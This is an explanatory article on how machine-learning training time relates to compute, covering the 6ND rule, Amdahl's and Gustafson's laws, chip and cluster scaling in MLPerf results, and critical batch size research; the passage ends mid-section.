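# Whether training speed scales with compute in machine learning

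## What does it mean for training speed to scale with compute?

In machine learning, a program learns an ability from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. This happens during training, which takes so much arithmetic that a large run can occupy thousands of specialized chips for months. Training speed scales with compute if a system with ten times the computing power learns ten times as fast. Whether it does depends on what counts as learning, and on whether the extra power comes from better chips or from more of them.

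A model is a long formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the model's average prediction error. For a language model, it is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Perfect prediction would bring the loss to zero, but text can't be predicted perfectly, so some loss will always remain. The part that a better model or more data could remove is called the reducible loss.

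Training lowers the loss through a long series of small corrections. The computer runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and compares the predictions with the real text. It then works back through the formula (the backward pass) to find the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Finally it moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

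new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient at the old parameters

where η is a small number that sets the size of the move. Practical methods refine this formula, but they keep its shape. One such update is a training step, and the amount of data that goes into it is the batch size. The gradient holds only for the parameters at which the computer worked it out, so the next step has to wait for this one to finish. Inside a step there is no such queue. The pieces of text in a batch do not depend on one another, and a thousand chips can work on a thousand pieces at once.

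### Compute, hardware speed and time

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hardware speed is the rate at which a chip performs those operations, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA lists the peak speed of its H100 chip as 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format common in training and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format. Switching from the 16-bit format to the 8-bit one doubles the chip's peak speed but doesn't change the number of operations in the training run.

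A short rule gives the compute for most language models. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2*N* operations for a model with *N* parameters. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to trace the error both to the parameters and to the intermediate results that link one layer to the next. That makes 6*N* operations per token, and over *D* tokens:

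*C* ≈ 6*ND*

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models give this formula as one of two ways to estimate training compute. Their worked examples show how much the amount of data matters. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model six times its size trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

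For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, *N* in the rule is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. It gets 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. If the model used every parameter on every token, the figure would be about thirty times higher.

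The Commission's other method starts from the hardware. One multiplies the number of chips, the duration, the peak speed of a chip, and the utilization, which is the share of the peak that training achieves. Turned round, the same formula gives the training time:

training time = compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, to check the equation against a real run. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 H100s at 38 to 43 percent utilization. The 6*ND* rule gives 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹², or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. At 40 percent utilization, the full cluster performs about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, training would take 5.9 million seconds, or a little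 under 70 days.

The real run took somewhat longer than the estimated 68 days. Meta reports that it used 30.84 million chip-hours, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips, or more calendar days if part of the run used fewer chips. Two omissions probably account for most of the gap. The 6*ND* rule leaves out attention, the operations by which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another. NVIDIA's fuller count for this model is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9 percent above the rule, which would raise the estimate from 68 days to 74. The estimate also leaves out breakdowns. In one 54-day window (sometimes mistaken for the length of the whole run), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them from hardware faults, and it reports that useful training took up just over 90 percent of elapsed time. An error of about 15 percent is respectable for a formula with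 four inputs, and it is within the 30 percent that the Commission accepts.

### Three relations in one question

By the time equation, doubling the number of chips or their speed halves training time only if utilization stays constant as the hardware grows and the job still needs the same compute. Neither condition is guaranteed. Utilization is defined as whatever fraction makes the equation hold, so the equation does not ensure that it stays constant. The question "Does training scale with compute?" also covers three relations, and the answer can differ for each.

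One meaning is how long it takes to reach a given loss on faster chips. When a developer replaces each chip with one of twice the peak speed, the learning process stays the same, and training time halves if the memory and network can supply data fast enough.

Another meaning is the time it takes to reach the same fixed result on more chips. This requires dividing the work among the chips and combining their results at every step. In Meta's run, with the batch held at 16 million tokens, 8,192 chips achieved 430 trillion FLOP/s each and 16,384 chips achieved 400 trillion each. Doubling the chips therefore made training about 1.9 times as fast. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the loss to the smaller share of the batch that went to each group of chips. The loss is mild, but this was a single doubling by an experienced team that had tuned its system for the purpose.

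The remaining relation is between compute and the quality of the result, and it would matter even if utilization never fell. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on roughly the same amount of text. The smallest took 1.46 million chip-hours and scored 66.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The middle one took 4.8 times as many chip-hours and scored 79.3. The largest took 4.4 times as many as the middle one and scored 85.2, so a similar multiple of compute produced less than half the improvement. This is only a rough indication, because test scores have to flatten as they near 100, and loss is a cleaner measure. Still, it shows how a laboratory could train any given model in half the time on twice the chips and yet need more compute for each further improvement than for the last.

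### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Computer scientists argued over the effect of adding processors long before anyone trained a language model. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer then at IBM, pointed out that some of the work in any program has to happen in sequence. In the production computing of his day, about 40 percent of executed instructions went on "data management housekeeping". He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third, and concluded that the housekeeping alone would cap throughput at five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears his name came later. If a fraction *s* of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly among *n* processors, then

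speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and one of those hours is serial. On 1,000 processors the other 99 hours shrink to about six minutes, but the serial hour doesn't shrink, so the job takes 1.1 hours. That is a speed-up of about 91, and more than nine tenths of the machine's capacity is wasted. With 10,000 processors the speed-up is 99, and no number of processors will bring it to 100, because one percent of the work is serial.

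*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results that seemed to contradict Amdahl's law. Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial fractions were between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's law allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the team reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

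The explanation is that they had not kept the job fixed. People who get a bigger machine, Gustafson argued, rarely run the old problem on it to save time. They use a finer grid or more time steps, and let the program run about as long as before. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the serial part (loading the program, for instance) stays much the same. If *s′* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, then

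scaled speed-up = *n* − (*n* − 1) × *s′*

With 1,000 processors and *s′* at 1 percent, this comes to 990, against 91 from Amdahl's formula.

The two results are consistent because the 1 percent is a share of a different time in each. Amdahl's is a share of the time the job would take on one processor, while Gustafson's is a share of the time the enlarged job takes on the full machine. Gustafson's 1 percent is about a thousandth of a percent of the time the enlarged job would take on one processor, and with that figure Amdahl's formula also gives 990. The disagreement was over which question a user has in mind, and engineers now call the two questions strong and weak scaling. Strong scaling describes how the time for a fixed job falls as processors are added. Weak scaling describes how the time changes when the job grows in proportion to the number of processors.

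AI developers have mostly behaved as Gustafson expected. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares Llama 3.1 with the original Transformer of 2017, the ancestor of today's language models. The Transformer was trained on 8 chips for 12 hours. Llama 3.1 used some 2,000 times as many chips, each much faster, and trained for over a hundred times as long. Epoch AI found that across leading models since 2018, hardware speed grew about 1.4-fold a year, the number of chips 1.7-fold, and training time 1.5-fold.

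Good weak scaling is therefore no evidence that a given model can be trained sooner. Gustafson's speed-up compares the enlarged job with a hypothetical run of that same job on one processor. The user waits as long as before but gets more work done, such as a finer grid in a physics simulation or more parameters and tokens in machine learning. Neither law covers how much more the model learns as a result.

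### What can break proportionality

The first limit is that training steps must run in sequence. Meta planned 1.2 million steps for the main phase of Llama 3.1 405B. By the 6*ND* rule, a step on 16 million tokens takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the full cluster completes in roughly six seconds. More chips can shorten each step, but step 500,000 still cannot start until step 499,999 has ended. A larger batch reduces the number of steps, but beyond the critical batch size, doubling the batch no longer comes close to halving the steps.

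Data movement also limits training speed. Chips that share a training step have to exchange gradients before the update, and chips that share a single layer have to exchange results far more often. The time each exchange takes depends on bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry per second) and latency (the delay before even the smallest message arrives). As each chip's portion of the arithmetic shrinks, the exchanges take up more of the step, and utilization falls. Utilization also falls with faster chips if their memory and links don't improve at the same rate.

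Each further equal reduction in the loss takes more compute than the one before. The hardware doesn't cause this, since it would happen even on a cluster with perfect utilization. It also happens when developers divide the compute between parameters and data in the best way they know, which researchers call the compute-optimal split.

Some training also has to wait for new data from the outside world. A model that learns from a robot's attempts to pick things up, or from a laboratory test that takes a day, gets data only as fast as the robot moves or the test finishes. Faster chips would not speed this up, though more robots or laboratory benches would, up to a point. A language model that learns from stored text doesn't have to wait, because the text already exists.

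## Does training finish sooner in proportion when chips are faster or more numerous?

Training time falls in exact proportion to hardware speed when every part of a cluster speeds up equally. If the arithmetic, the memory, and the links between chips all run *k* times faster, and the delay before each message arrives is *k* times shorter, the same computation takes 1/*k* as long, no matter how much of it has to happen in sequence.

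To see why, take any single operation. It can start when the last of its inputs is ready, so

finish time = latest finish time among the inputs + duration

If every operation takes 1/*k* as long, operations that wait for nothing finish in 1/*k* of the old time. Operations that need only those results can then start after 1/*k* of the old wait, and since they also take 1/*k* as long, they too finish in 1/*k* of the old time. The same holds for each later operation, so the whole run takes 1/*k* as long. The computed numbers don't change, so the trained model is the same.

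Amdahl's law doesn't limit the speed-up from making every part of the computer *k* times faster, because the serial work also speeds up. Each training step still has to follow the one before, but it takes 1/*k* as long. The model takes the same steps on the same data, so the argument doesn't need a theory of learning. The argument fails when training has to wait for something outside the computer, such as a robot arm, or when some parts of the machine improve more than others.

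Different parts of the hardware usually improve at different rates. Between NVIDIA's V100 chip of 2017 and its H100 of 2022, peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about eightfold, while memory bandwidth rose less than fourfold and the bandwidth of the links between neighboring chips rose threefold. Newer hardware also can't reduce latency below the time a signal takes to travel through the cable, which is about 5 nanoseconds per meter.

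### Arithmetic against data movement

How much a chip gains from faster arithmetic depends on how many operations it performs for each byte it fetches. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, puts this in a formula:

time ≥ the larger of (operations / peak speed) and (bytes moved / bandwidth)

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with *d* rows and *d* columns each produces a table with *d*² entries. Each entry takes *d* multiplications and about as many additions, so the product takes about 2*d*³ operations. The chip has to read both tables from memory and write the product back, which moves at least 3*d*² numbers, or 6*d*² bytes in a 16-bit format. It therefore performs at most about *d*/3 operations per byte moved. Larger tables require less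 data movement per operation because the chip uses each number it fetches more often.

An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The chip therefore needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, which in this example means tables of about 890 rows. On a 256-row product, the arithmetic takes 0.03 microseconds and the transfers take 0.12, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. On a 4,096-row product, the arithmetic takes 139 microseconds and the transfers take 30. A graph of attainable speed against operations per byte rises in a straight line and then goes flat at the chip's peak, and this shape gives the roofline model its name.

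If the next chip doubles the peak speed and keeps the same memory, the 4,096-row product runs twice as fast and the 256-row product doesn't speed up. A 1,200-row product speeds up by a factor of 1.35, because its arithmetic drops from 3.5 microseconds to 1.7 but its transfers still take 2.6.

The same comparison applies to the links between chips, with bytes sent in place of bytes fetched. Mixture-of-experts models send a lot of data relative to the arithmetic they do. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token, so it needs little arithmetic per token for its size. But the sets of parameters it chooses among (the experts) sit on different chips. According to NVIDIA, each mixture-of-experts layer has to send every token to the chips that hold its experts and then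 collect the results, in both the forward and the backward pass. In a rack of 72 GB300 chips, NVIDIA's 2025 generation, each chip has 1.8 terabytes per second of link bandwidth within the rack but 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second between racks, which is an order of magnitude less.

The formula takes the larger of the two times, which a real program achieves only if it moves the next data while it works on the current data. Otherwise the two times add up. NVIDIA reports that its engineers overlapped nearly all of the expert traffic with arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3 training, which made the whole run 8 percent faster.

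### Timing to a fixed result

Training times can be compared fairly only if every run stops at the same accuracy, because a team that accepts lower accuracy can stop sooner. The early speed records on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs, were not quite comparable in this way. In June 2017 researchers at Facebook trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in one hour on 256 NVIDIA P100 chips. That November the Japanese company Preferred Networks needed 15 minutes on 1,024 chips of the same type, so four times the chips gave four times the speed. Google cut the time to 2.2 minutes in 2018 and Fujitsu to 75 seconds in 2019, both on newer chips. But Facebook's model classified about 76 percent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 74.9 percent for Preferred Networks' model and 75.1 percent for Fujitsu's.

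MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, removes this freedom by setting a quality target for each test. The target for ImageNet was 75.9 percent until MLCommons dropped that test after round 4.1. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, the score is the wall-clock time the model takes to reach the target. Participants run each test several times, discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest, which still leaves an error of very roughly 5 percent on most tests. They must all train the same model in the closed division but can change it in the open division.

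The language-model tests cover only a small part of a real training run. For the DeepSeek-V3 test, MLCommons (2026) supplies a trained model that has been adapted over 50 steps to a different way of splitting text into tokens. Participants continue training it until its loss falls to 3.6. Each batch must contain at least 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens. At the speed NVIDIA reports, a run on 256 GB300 chips would process about 2.7 billion tokens in around 40 steps. DeepSeek trained the original model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

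### Faster chips

Round 6.1 of the benchmark, published in November 2026, included the first results for Vera Rubin, the successor to GB300. NVIDIA (2026) compared the two at equal chip counts on all seven tests. With 1,024 chips each, Vera Rubin took 4.14 minutes on DeepSeek-V3 and GB300 took 8.03, so Vera Rubin was nearly twice as fast. It was 1.6 times as fast on two smaller language models, 1.5 times as fast on an image generator and on fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, and 1.4 times as fast on a recommendation system and a reinforcement learning test.

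The main components had all improved by more than most of these gains. When NVIDIA announced the Rubin chip in January 2026, it specified a peak of 35,000 trillion operations per second for training in a 4-bit format, about 2.3 times what it lists for the GB300, and nearly 2.8 times the GB300's memory bandwidth. Vera Rubin's links carry 3.6 terabytes per second per chip, twice the GB300's figure.

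By the uniform speed-up argument, a machine in which every part is at least twice as fast should run the same program at least twice as fast. Only DeepSeek-V3 came close to a twofold speed-up, so in the other six tests something must have improved by less than a factor of two. Latency is a likely cause, because six of the tests ran on 128 chips or fewer and mostly involved smaller models, which do their arithmetic in short bursts, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the running time. Immature software is another likely cause, since NVIDIA reports that reruns with a newer software version were already faster on three of the tests.

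The previous generation change gave a similar result. With 512 chips on Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA cut the time from 269 minutes on Hopper (the H100's generation) to 121 minutes on the GB200, a factor of 2.2. Peak 8-bit arithmetic speed rose about 2.5-fold between the two, and link bandwidth doubled.

A published speed ratio between two chips depends on how well the software for each was optimized, as well as on the hardware. Over three months in 2026, NVIDIA's engineers raised the training speed of the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip without changing the hardware. This made training about 1.3 times as fast, a gain nearly as large as a new generation of chips brought on some of the tests.

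### More chips

Round 6.0, from June 2026, has results for the same chip at many cluster sizes. The cloud company CoreWeave ran the three largest GB300 clusters in the DeepSeek-V3 test and reports its times in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion*, a collection of statements by participants. The other times below come from Mujtaba's list of the round's results in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight*. Efficiency is the speed-up divided by the ratio of chip counts, both relative to the smallest cluster in each test.

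| Test | GB300 chips | Minutes | Speed-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 27.6 | 1 | 100% |
| | 2,048 | 5.54 | 5.0 | 62% |
| | 4,096 | 3.09 | 8.9 | 56% |
| | 8,192 | 2.02 | 13.7 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 123.7 | 1 | 100% |
| | 8 | 63.5 | 1.9 | 97% |
| | 16 | 33.4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| | 32 | 20.2 | 6.1 | 77% |
| | 64 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 62% |
| | 512 | 4.64 | 26.7 | 21% |

On DeepSeek-V3, 32 times as many chips made training 13.7 times as fast. The smallest cluster used 118 chip-hours and the largest 276, so at a fixed hourly price per chip, the faster run costs 2.3 times as much. In CoreWeave's results, going from 2,048 to 4,096 chips made training 1.79 times as fast, and the next doubling made it only 1.53 times as fast. These diminishing returns contradict CoreWeave's description of its scaling as near-linear. CoreWeave also tells customers on its site that they can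 speed up training without diminishing returns from communication bottlenecks.

Those three times fit Amdahl's law fairly well. If 0.85 minutes of the run stay fixed and the rest halves each time the number of chips doubles, the 4,096-chip run should take 3.2 minutes, and CoreWeave measured 3.09. Three measurements can't establish a minimum time, especially with an error of several percent in each, but they suggest that a good deal of a two-minute run is time that more chips would not remove.

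Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, loses efficiency much earlier, falling at 64 chips to the level DeepSeek-V3 has at 2,048. Using 512 chips instead of 64, eight times as many, made training only 2.7 times as fast. Losses can also be substantial on ordinary company networks. The network manufacturer Cisco reports 76 to 80 percent efficiency when doubling the number of chips in language-model training, which makes training at most 1.6 times as fast.

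The older GB200 gained less speed from added chips than the GB300 did over the same range of cluster sizes. Its training time on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 33.4 minutes with 256 chips to 3.34 with 8,192, a tenfold speedup from 32 times as many chips. Part of the reason may be the GB300's larger memory. NVIDIA explains that fitting more of the model on each chip lets developers spread it over smaller groups of chips, which spend less time waiting for one another. But different companies ran these tests, and some may have tuned their systems better. That applies within the GB300 results too, since CoreWeave did not run the 256-chip test.

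In round 6.1, NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-V3 on 10,240 GB300 chips, the largest cluster of the round. This was the fastest run on that test, so it took less than the 4.14 minutes that a tenth as many Vera Rubin chips took.

### Lost throughput and extra data

A larger cluster can fall short of proportional speed-up because each chip processes less data per second, or because the model needs more data to reach the target. The speed-up is the product of two ratios:

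speed-up = (data per second on the large cluster / data per second on the small one) × (data needed on the small cluster / data needed on the large one)

Adding chips can increase the amount of data needed for training because developers usually enlarge the batch to keep the chips busy, sometimes past the critical batch size. *Accelerating ResNet50 Training on the IPU*, from the British chip maker Graphcore, describes this trade-off on ImageNet. Graphcore could have scaled almost linearly by increasing the batch size with the system size, but the model would then have needed more passes over the data.

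MLCommons keeps records that could separate the two ratios. For a given batch size, its engineers train the reference version of a model many times and record how much data each run needs, figures known as reference convergence points (RCPs). According to Dell Technologies' *MLPerf Training introduction*, a program compares each submission with them to catch entries that reach the target on less data than the reference did. A bug report by the GitHub user psyhtest, *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, includes one record for Llama 3.1 8B. At a batch size of 32 sequences, 20 reference runs needed between 196,608 and 233,472 sequences, with a mean of 215,040, so chance alone changed the data requirement by up to 19 percent.

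At that batch size, a cluster of 512 chips would have 16 chips working on each sequence. MLCommons lets participants choose the batch size in this test, and those with hundreds of chips have good reason to choose a larger one. Some of the drop to 21 percent efficiency on Llama 3.1 8B therefore probably comes from processing extra data. The size of that share depends on the reference figure for the larger batch.

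For DeepSeek-V3, MLCommons requires at least 15,360 sequences per batch and aims for between 15,000 and 18,000, so small and large clusters need roughly the same amount of data. The fall to 43 percent must therefore come almost entirely from lost throughput. A batch of the minimum size gives each chip 60 sequences on 256 chips, but fewer than two on 8,192. At the per-chip speed that NVIDIA reports for the smaller cluster, two sequences take little more than a second to process. The chips then exchange gradients, and the slowest chip or link determines when the exchange ends.

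Meta's Llama run could add chips with less waste, losing only 7 percent of its speed per chip when their number doubled. Each step took about six seconds, because the model used all its parameters on every token and the chips were slower. Faster chips spend less time on arithmetic between exchanges of data, so it is harder to add more of them without waste.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) produced the clearest evidence on how much extra data training can need. It ran the Llama 3.1 405B test, which MLCommons also starts from a trained model, on a single rack of GB300s. The first run took 475 minutes. For an open-division entry, HPE shortened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the updates grow to full size, and the time fell to 158 minutes. Using a smaller batch as well cut it to 50 minutes.

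CoreWeave needed 9.77 minutes for the same test on 4,096 GB300s. Compared with HPE's first run, it used 57 times as many chips and was 49 times as fast, an efficiency of 85 percent. A shorter warm-up might have helped CoreWeave just as much, so that part of HPE's gain is weak evidence about scaling. The smaller batch, which made the single rack about three times as fast, does matter for scaling because thousands of chips could not have shared it efficiently. If the small cluster uses the batch that suits it, the efficiency of the large one drops from 85 percent to about 27 percent. This is a rough estimate from two companies' runs, but a factor of three is too large to be explained by noise.

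The DeepSeek-V3 figures may overstate the speed-up for the same reason. MLCommons found that the model still ran efficiently with batches as small as 512 sequences, but set the high minimum partly because DeepSeek itself had used batches that large. A team with 256 chips that was free to choose its batch size might well finish in under 27.6 minutes, and the speed-up from using 8,192 chips would then be smaller than 13.7.

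### How an efficiency of 97 percent comes about

Vendors often report efficiencies much higher than 43 percent, and the figures can be correct. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, gives about 97 percent for Vera Rubin on DeepSeek-V3, where four times as many chips cut the time to reach the target from 16 minutes to about four. But the comparison is between 256 chips and 1,024, and at 1,024 each chip still has 15 sequences per step. If every further quadrupling also kept 97 percent, 8,192 chips would have an efficiency of 93 percent relative to 256. The GB300 results suggest it would be far lower.

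For the GB300, NVIDIA gives an even higher figure over the same range, 98.5 percent, which compares speed per chip, in FLOP/s, on 256 and 1,024 chips. Speed per chip does not account for how much data the model needs to reach the target. A team could keep the figure near 100 percent by making the batch four times as large on four times as many chips, and the model might still take more than a quarter of the original time to reach the target. Gustafson's scaled speed-up similarly counts all the extra work the machine does, whether or not the user needed it.

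Measured efficiency also depends on the baseline. CoreWeave's largest run has an efficiency of 68 percent relative to the company's own 2,048-chip run, and 43 percent relative to a 256-chip run.

Benchmark runs also avoid most of the problems that affect long training runs. Before its MLPerf runs, CoreWeave checked the cluster for weak links, overheating and mismatched firmware. Meta had an unexpected interruption about every three hours on its 16,384 chips, so a two-minute test will almost never be interrupted.

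## Why do larger batches stop shortening training?

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, so each step can move the parameters further and training needs fewer steps. Once the estimate is close to the exact gradient, adding more data to the batch barely changes the update, so training still needs about as many steps.

The exact gradient is an average over all the text that the training data come from. A batch only estimates it, as a poll estimates a national vote. Averaging *B* independent examples divides the variance of the estimate by *B*, so the typical error shrinks with the square root of *B*. Suppose the true gradient for one parameter is 1, and single examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 30. With 9 examples the typical error is 10, and the update goes the wrong way almost half the time. With 900 examples the error is 1, as large as the gradient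 itself, and with 90,000 it is 0.1. Going from 900 to 90,000 examples uses a hundred times as much data per step but only about doubles the progress per step.

### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived how much progress a step can make with a given batch. The argument is easiest to follow for a single parameter. Let *g* be the true gradient, σ² the variance of a single example's gradient, and *h* the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameter moves. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. If the loss near the current parameter is roughly a parabola, one step lowers it on average by

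expected fall in loss = η*g*² − ½η²*h*(*g*² + σ²/*B*)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the penalty for overshooting. Noise adds to the penalty because it makes the moves larger without making them more useful. A very small η gives up most of the gain, and a very large one lets the penalty take over. The best choice is η = (1/*h*) / (1 + σ²/(*g*²*B*)), and with it

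expected fall in loss = largest possible fall / (1 + noise scale / *B*), where noise scale = σ²/*g*²

In the example above, the gradient noise scale is 30²/1², or 900. A batch of 9 makes about 1 percent of the progress that an exact gradient would allow, a batch of 900 makes half, and a batch of 90,000 makes 99 percent.

With many parameters, the noise scale becomes tr(*H*Σ)/(*G*ᵀ*HG*), where *G* is the whole gradient, Σ is the covariance of the examples' gradients and *H* is the table of curvatures. Using *H* takes a lot of computation, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly used a simpler version, the sum of the variances divided by the squared length of the gradient. The two would be equal if the loss curved equally in all directions, but it doesn't.

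### Trading data for steps

If a step makes only 1/(1 + noise scale/*B*) of the possible progress, a run needs (1 + noise scale/*B*) times as many steps. The noise scale changes during training, so for a whole run McCandlish and colleagues replaced it with a kind of average, the critical batch size, which they found by fitting runs at many batch sizes:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

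data = minimum data × (1 + batch / critical batch)

The second line follows from the first because the data used equals the number of steps times the batch size. The minimum data therefore equals the minimum number of steps times the critical batch size.

| Batch size | Steps | Data |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |

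Raising the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the steps by a factor of 5.5 and takes 1.8 times the data. Another tenfold increase cuts the steps by a factor of only 1.8 and takes 5.5 times the data. Compute grows in proportion to the data, so the second increase uses 5.5 times as much compute but makes training less than twice as fast, even on a cluster with no communication overhead.

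The first formula can be written as steps = minimum steps + minimum data / batch. This has the same form as Amdahl's law, but the fixed term comes from the learning method, so better networks and software don't remove it.

The data formula also helps explain Hewlett Packard Enterprise's benchmark result, where a smaller batch made training on one rack about three times as fast. Under the formula, shrinking the batch can produce that speedup only if the original batch was at least twice the critical size. If the formula holds for that test, the standard entry gained nothing from most of the data it processed.

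### How well the formula holds

McCandlish and colleagues tested their formulas on tasks that ranged from reading handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size ran from 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for the full five-a-side version of Dota. For that version they could measure only the noise scale, and used the batch size the game team trained with as a lower bound on the critical batch size. Across the tasks, the simpler noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude.

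In an easy task, most examples call for similar parameter changes, so a few are enough to estimate the gradient, while a hard task needs more because the changes vary widely. Larger batches also become more useful within a single run, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the variation between examples' gradients stays about the same. The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more between the start and the end of training.

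The derivation looks only one step ahead and assumes the best learning rate at every step. The paper itself speaks of its "many unfounded assumptions". Stronger support for the general shape comes from Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, who assumed no formula. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of model, data and training method, and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. In every combination they found three regimes:

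- **Perfect scaling:** doubling the batch halves the steps.
- **Diminishing returns:** doubling the batch saves less than half the steps.
- **Maximal data parallelism:** a larger batch saves no steps at all.

The regimes began at very different batch sizes for different models. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than VGG-11, an older image classifier. A larger data set did not consistently allow larger batches. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence for the claim in some earlier papers that large batches in themselves produce worse models. They traced much of the disagreement to unequal training budgets and to learning rates that researchers had tuned for one batch size and reused at others.

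### More data allows larger batches

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of data size from that of model size for language models in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and counted the steps each needed to reach a fixed loss. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more data than it would under perfect scaling. This limit is stricter than the one above, which allows twice the minimum data, and it gives a batch roughly a fifth as large.

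For the largest model, the fitted number of training steps is about 3,900 + 43.4 million / batch, with the batch counted in sequences of 512 tokens. A batch of 256 sequences needs about 173,000 steps, while the critical batch size of 2,540 sequences, or 1.3 million tokens, needs about 21,000. Under this fit, training takes at least 3,900 steps at any batch size.

Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size grew with the amount of training data when they kept the model at 302 million parameters. When they instead kept the data at 3.07 billion tokens and varied the model, it grew only as *N*^0.087, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a model 14 times larger could use a batch only about a quarter larger. A possible explanation is the theoretical result that, as a suitably set-up network gets wider, its course through training approaches a limit, and beyond some width extra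 parameters no longer change how it responds to the batch size.

The fitted law in the paper's current version is

critical batch size = 22.91 × *D*^0.47

with the batch in sequences of 512 tokens and *D* in millions of tokens. The paper's caption gives *D* in billions, but its own forecast of 2,833 sequences for 30 billion tokens fits only if the unit is millions. The confusion matters when others reuse the numbers. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies the same coefficient and exponent with both quantities in tokens, which makes the batch about 29 percent too large. The exponent is less delicate. It is 0.48 if the limit allows 10 percent extra data and 0.44 if it allows 50 percent.

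The number of steps at the critical batch size follows directly:

steps = 1.2 × *D* / critical batch size ∝ *D* / *D*^0.47 = *D*^0.53

With 100 times the data, the critical batch size is about 9 times larger and training requires about 11 times as many steps. Even with unlimited chips, training takes about 11 times as long unless each step takes less time.

A developer could save time by exceeding the critical batch size and using data less efficiently, but the minimum number of training steps also rises with the amount of data. In fits by Zhang and colleagues, the minimum rose from about 1,300 steps for the smallest model to 3,900 for the largest, which trained on 14 times as much data.

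Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B allows a rough check of the law far outside the range of these experiments. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, over 600 times the largest amount in the compute-optimal runs. For that much data, the law gives a critical batch size of about 28 million tokens. Meta used 16 million, so according to the law it could have enlarged the batch somewhat without much waste.

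### The critical batch size during training

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) doubted that the noise scale is a sound way to choose a batch size for language models. Its derivation assumes that each update follows the gradient directly, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into updates) that rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. The simpler noise scale also assumes equal curvature in all directions. If the curvature is unequal, a developer doesn't know what factor would convert the noise scale into a batch size, or whether any fixed factor exists.

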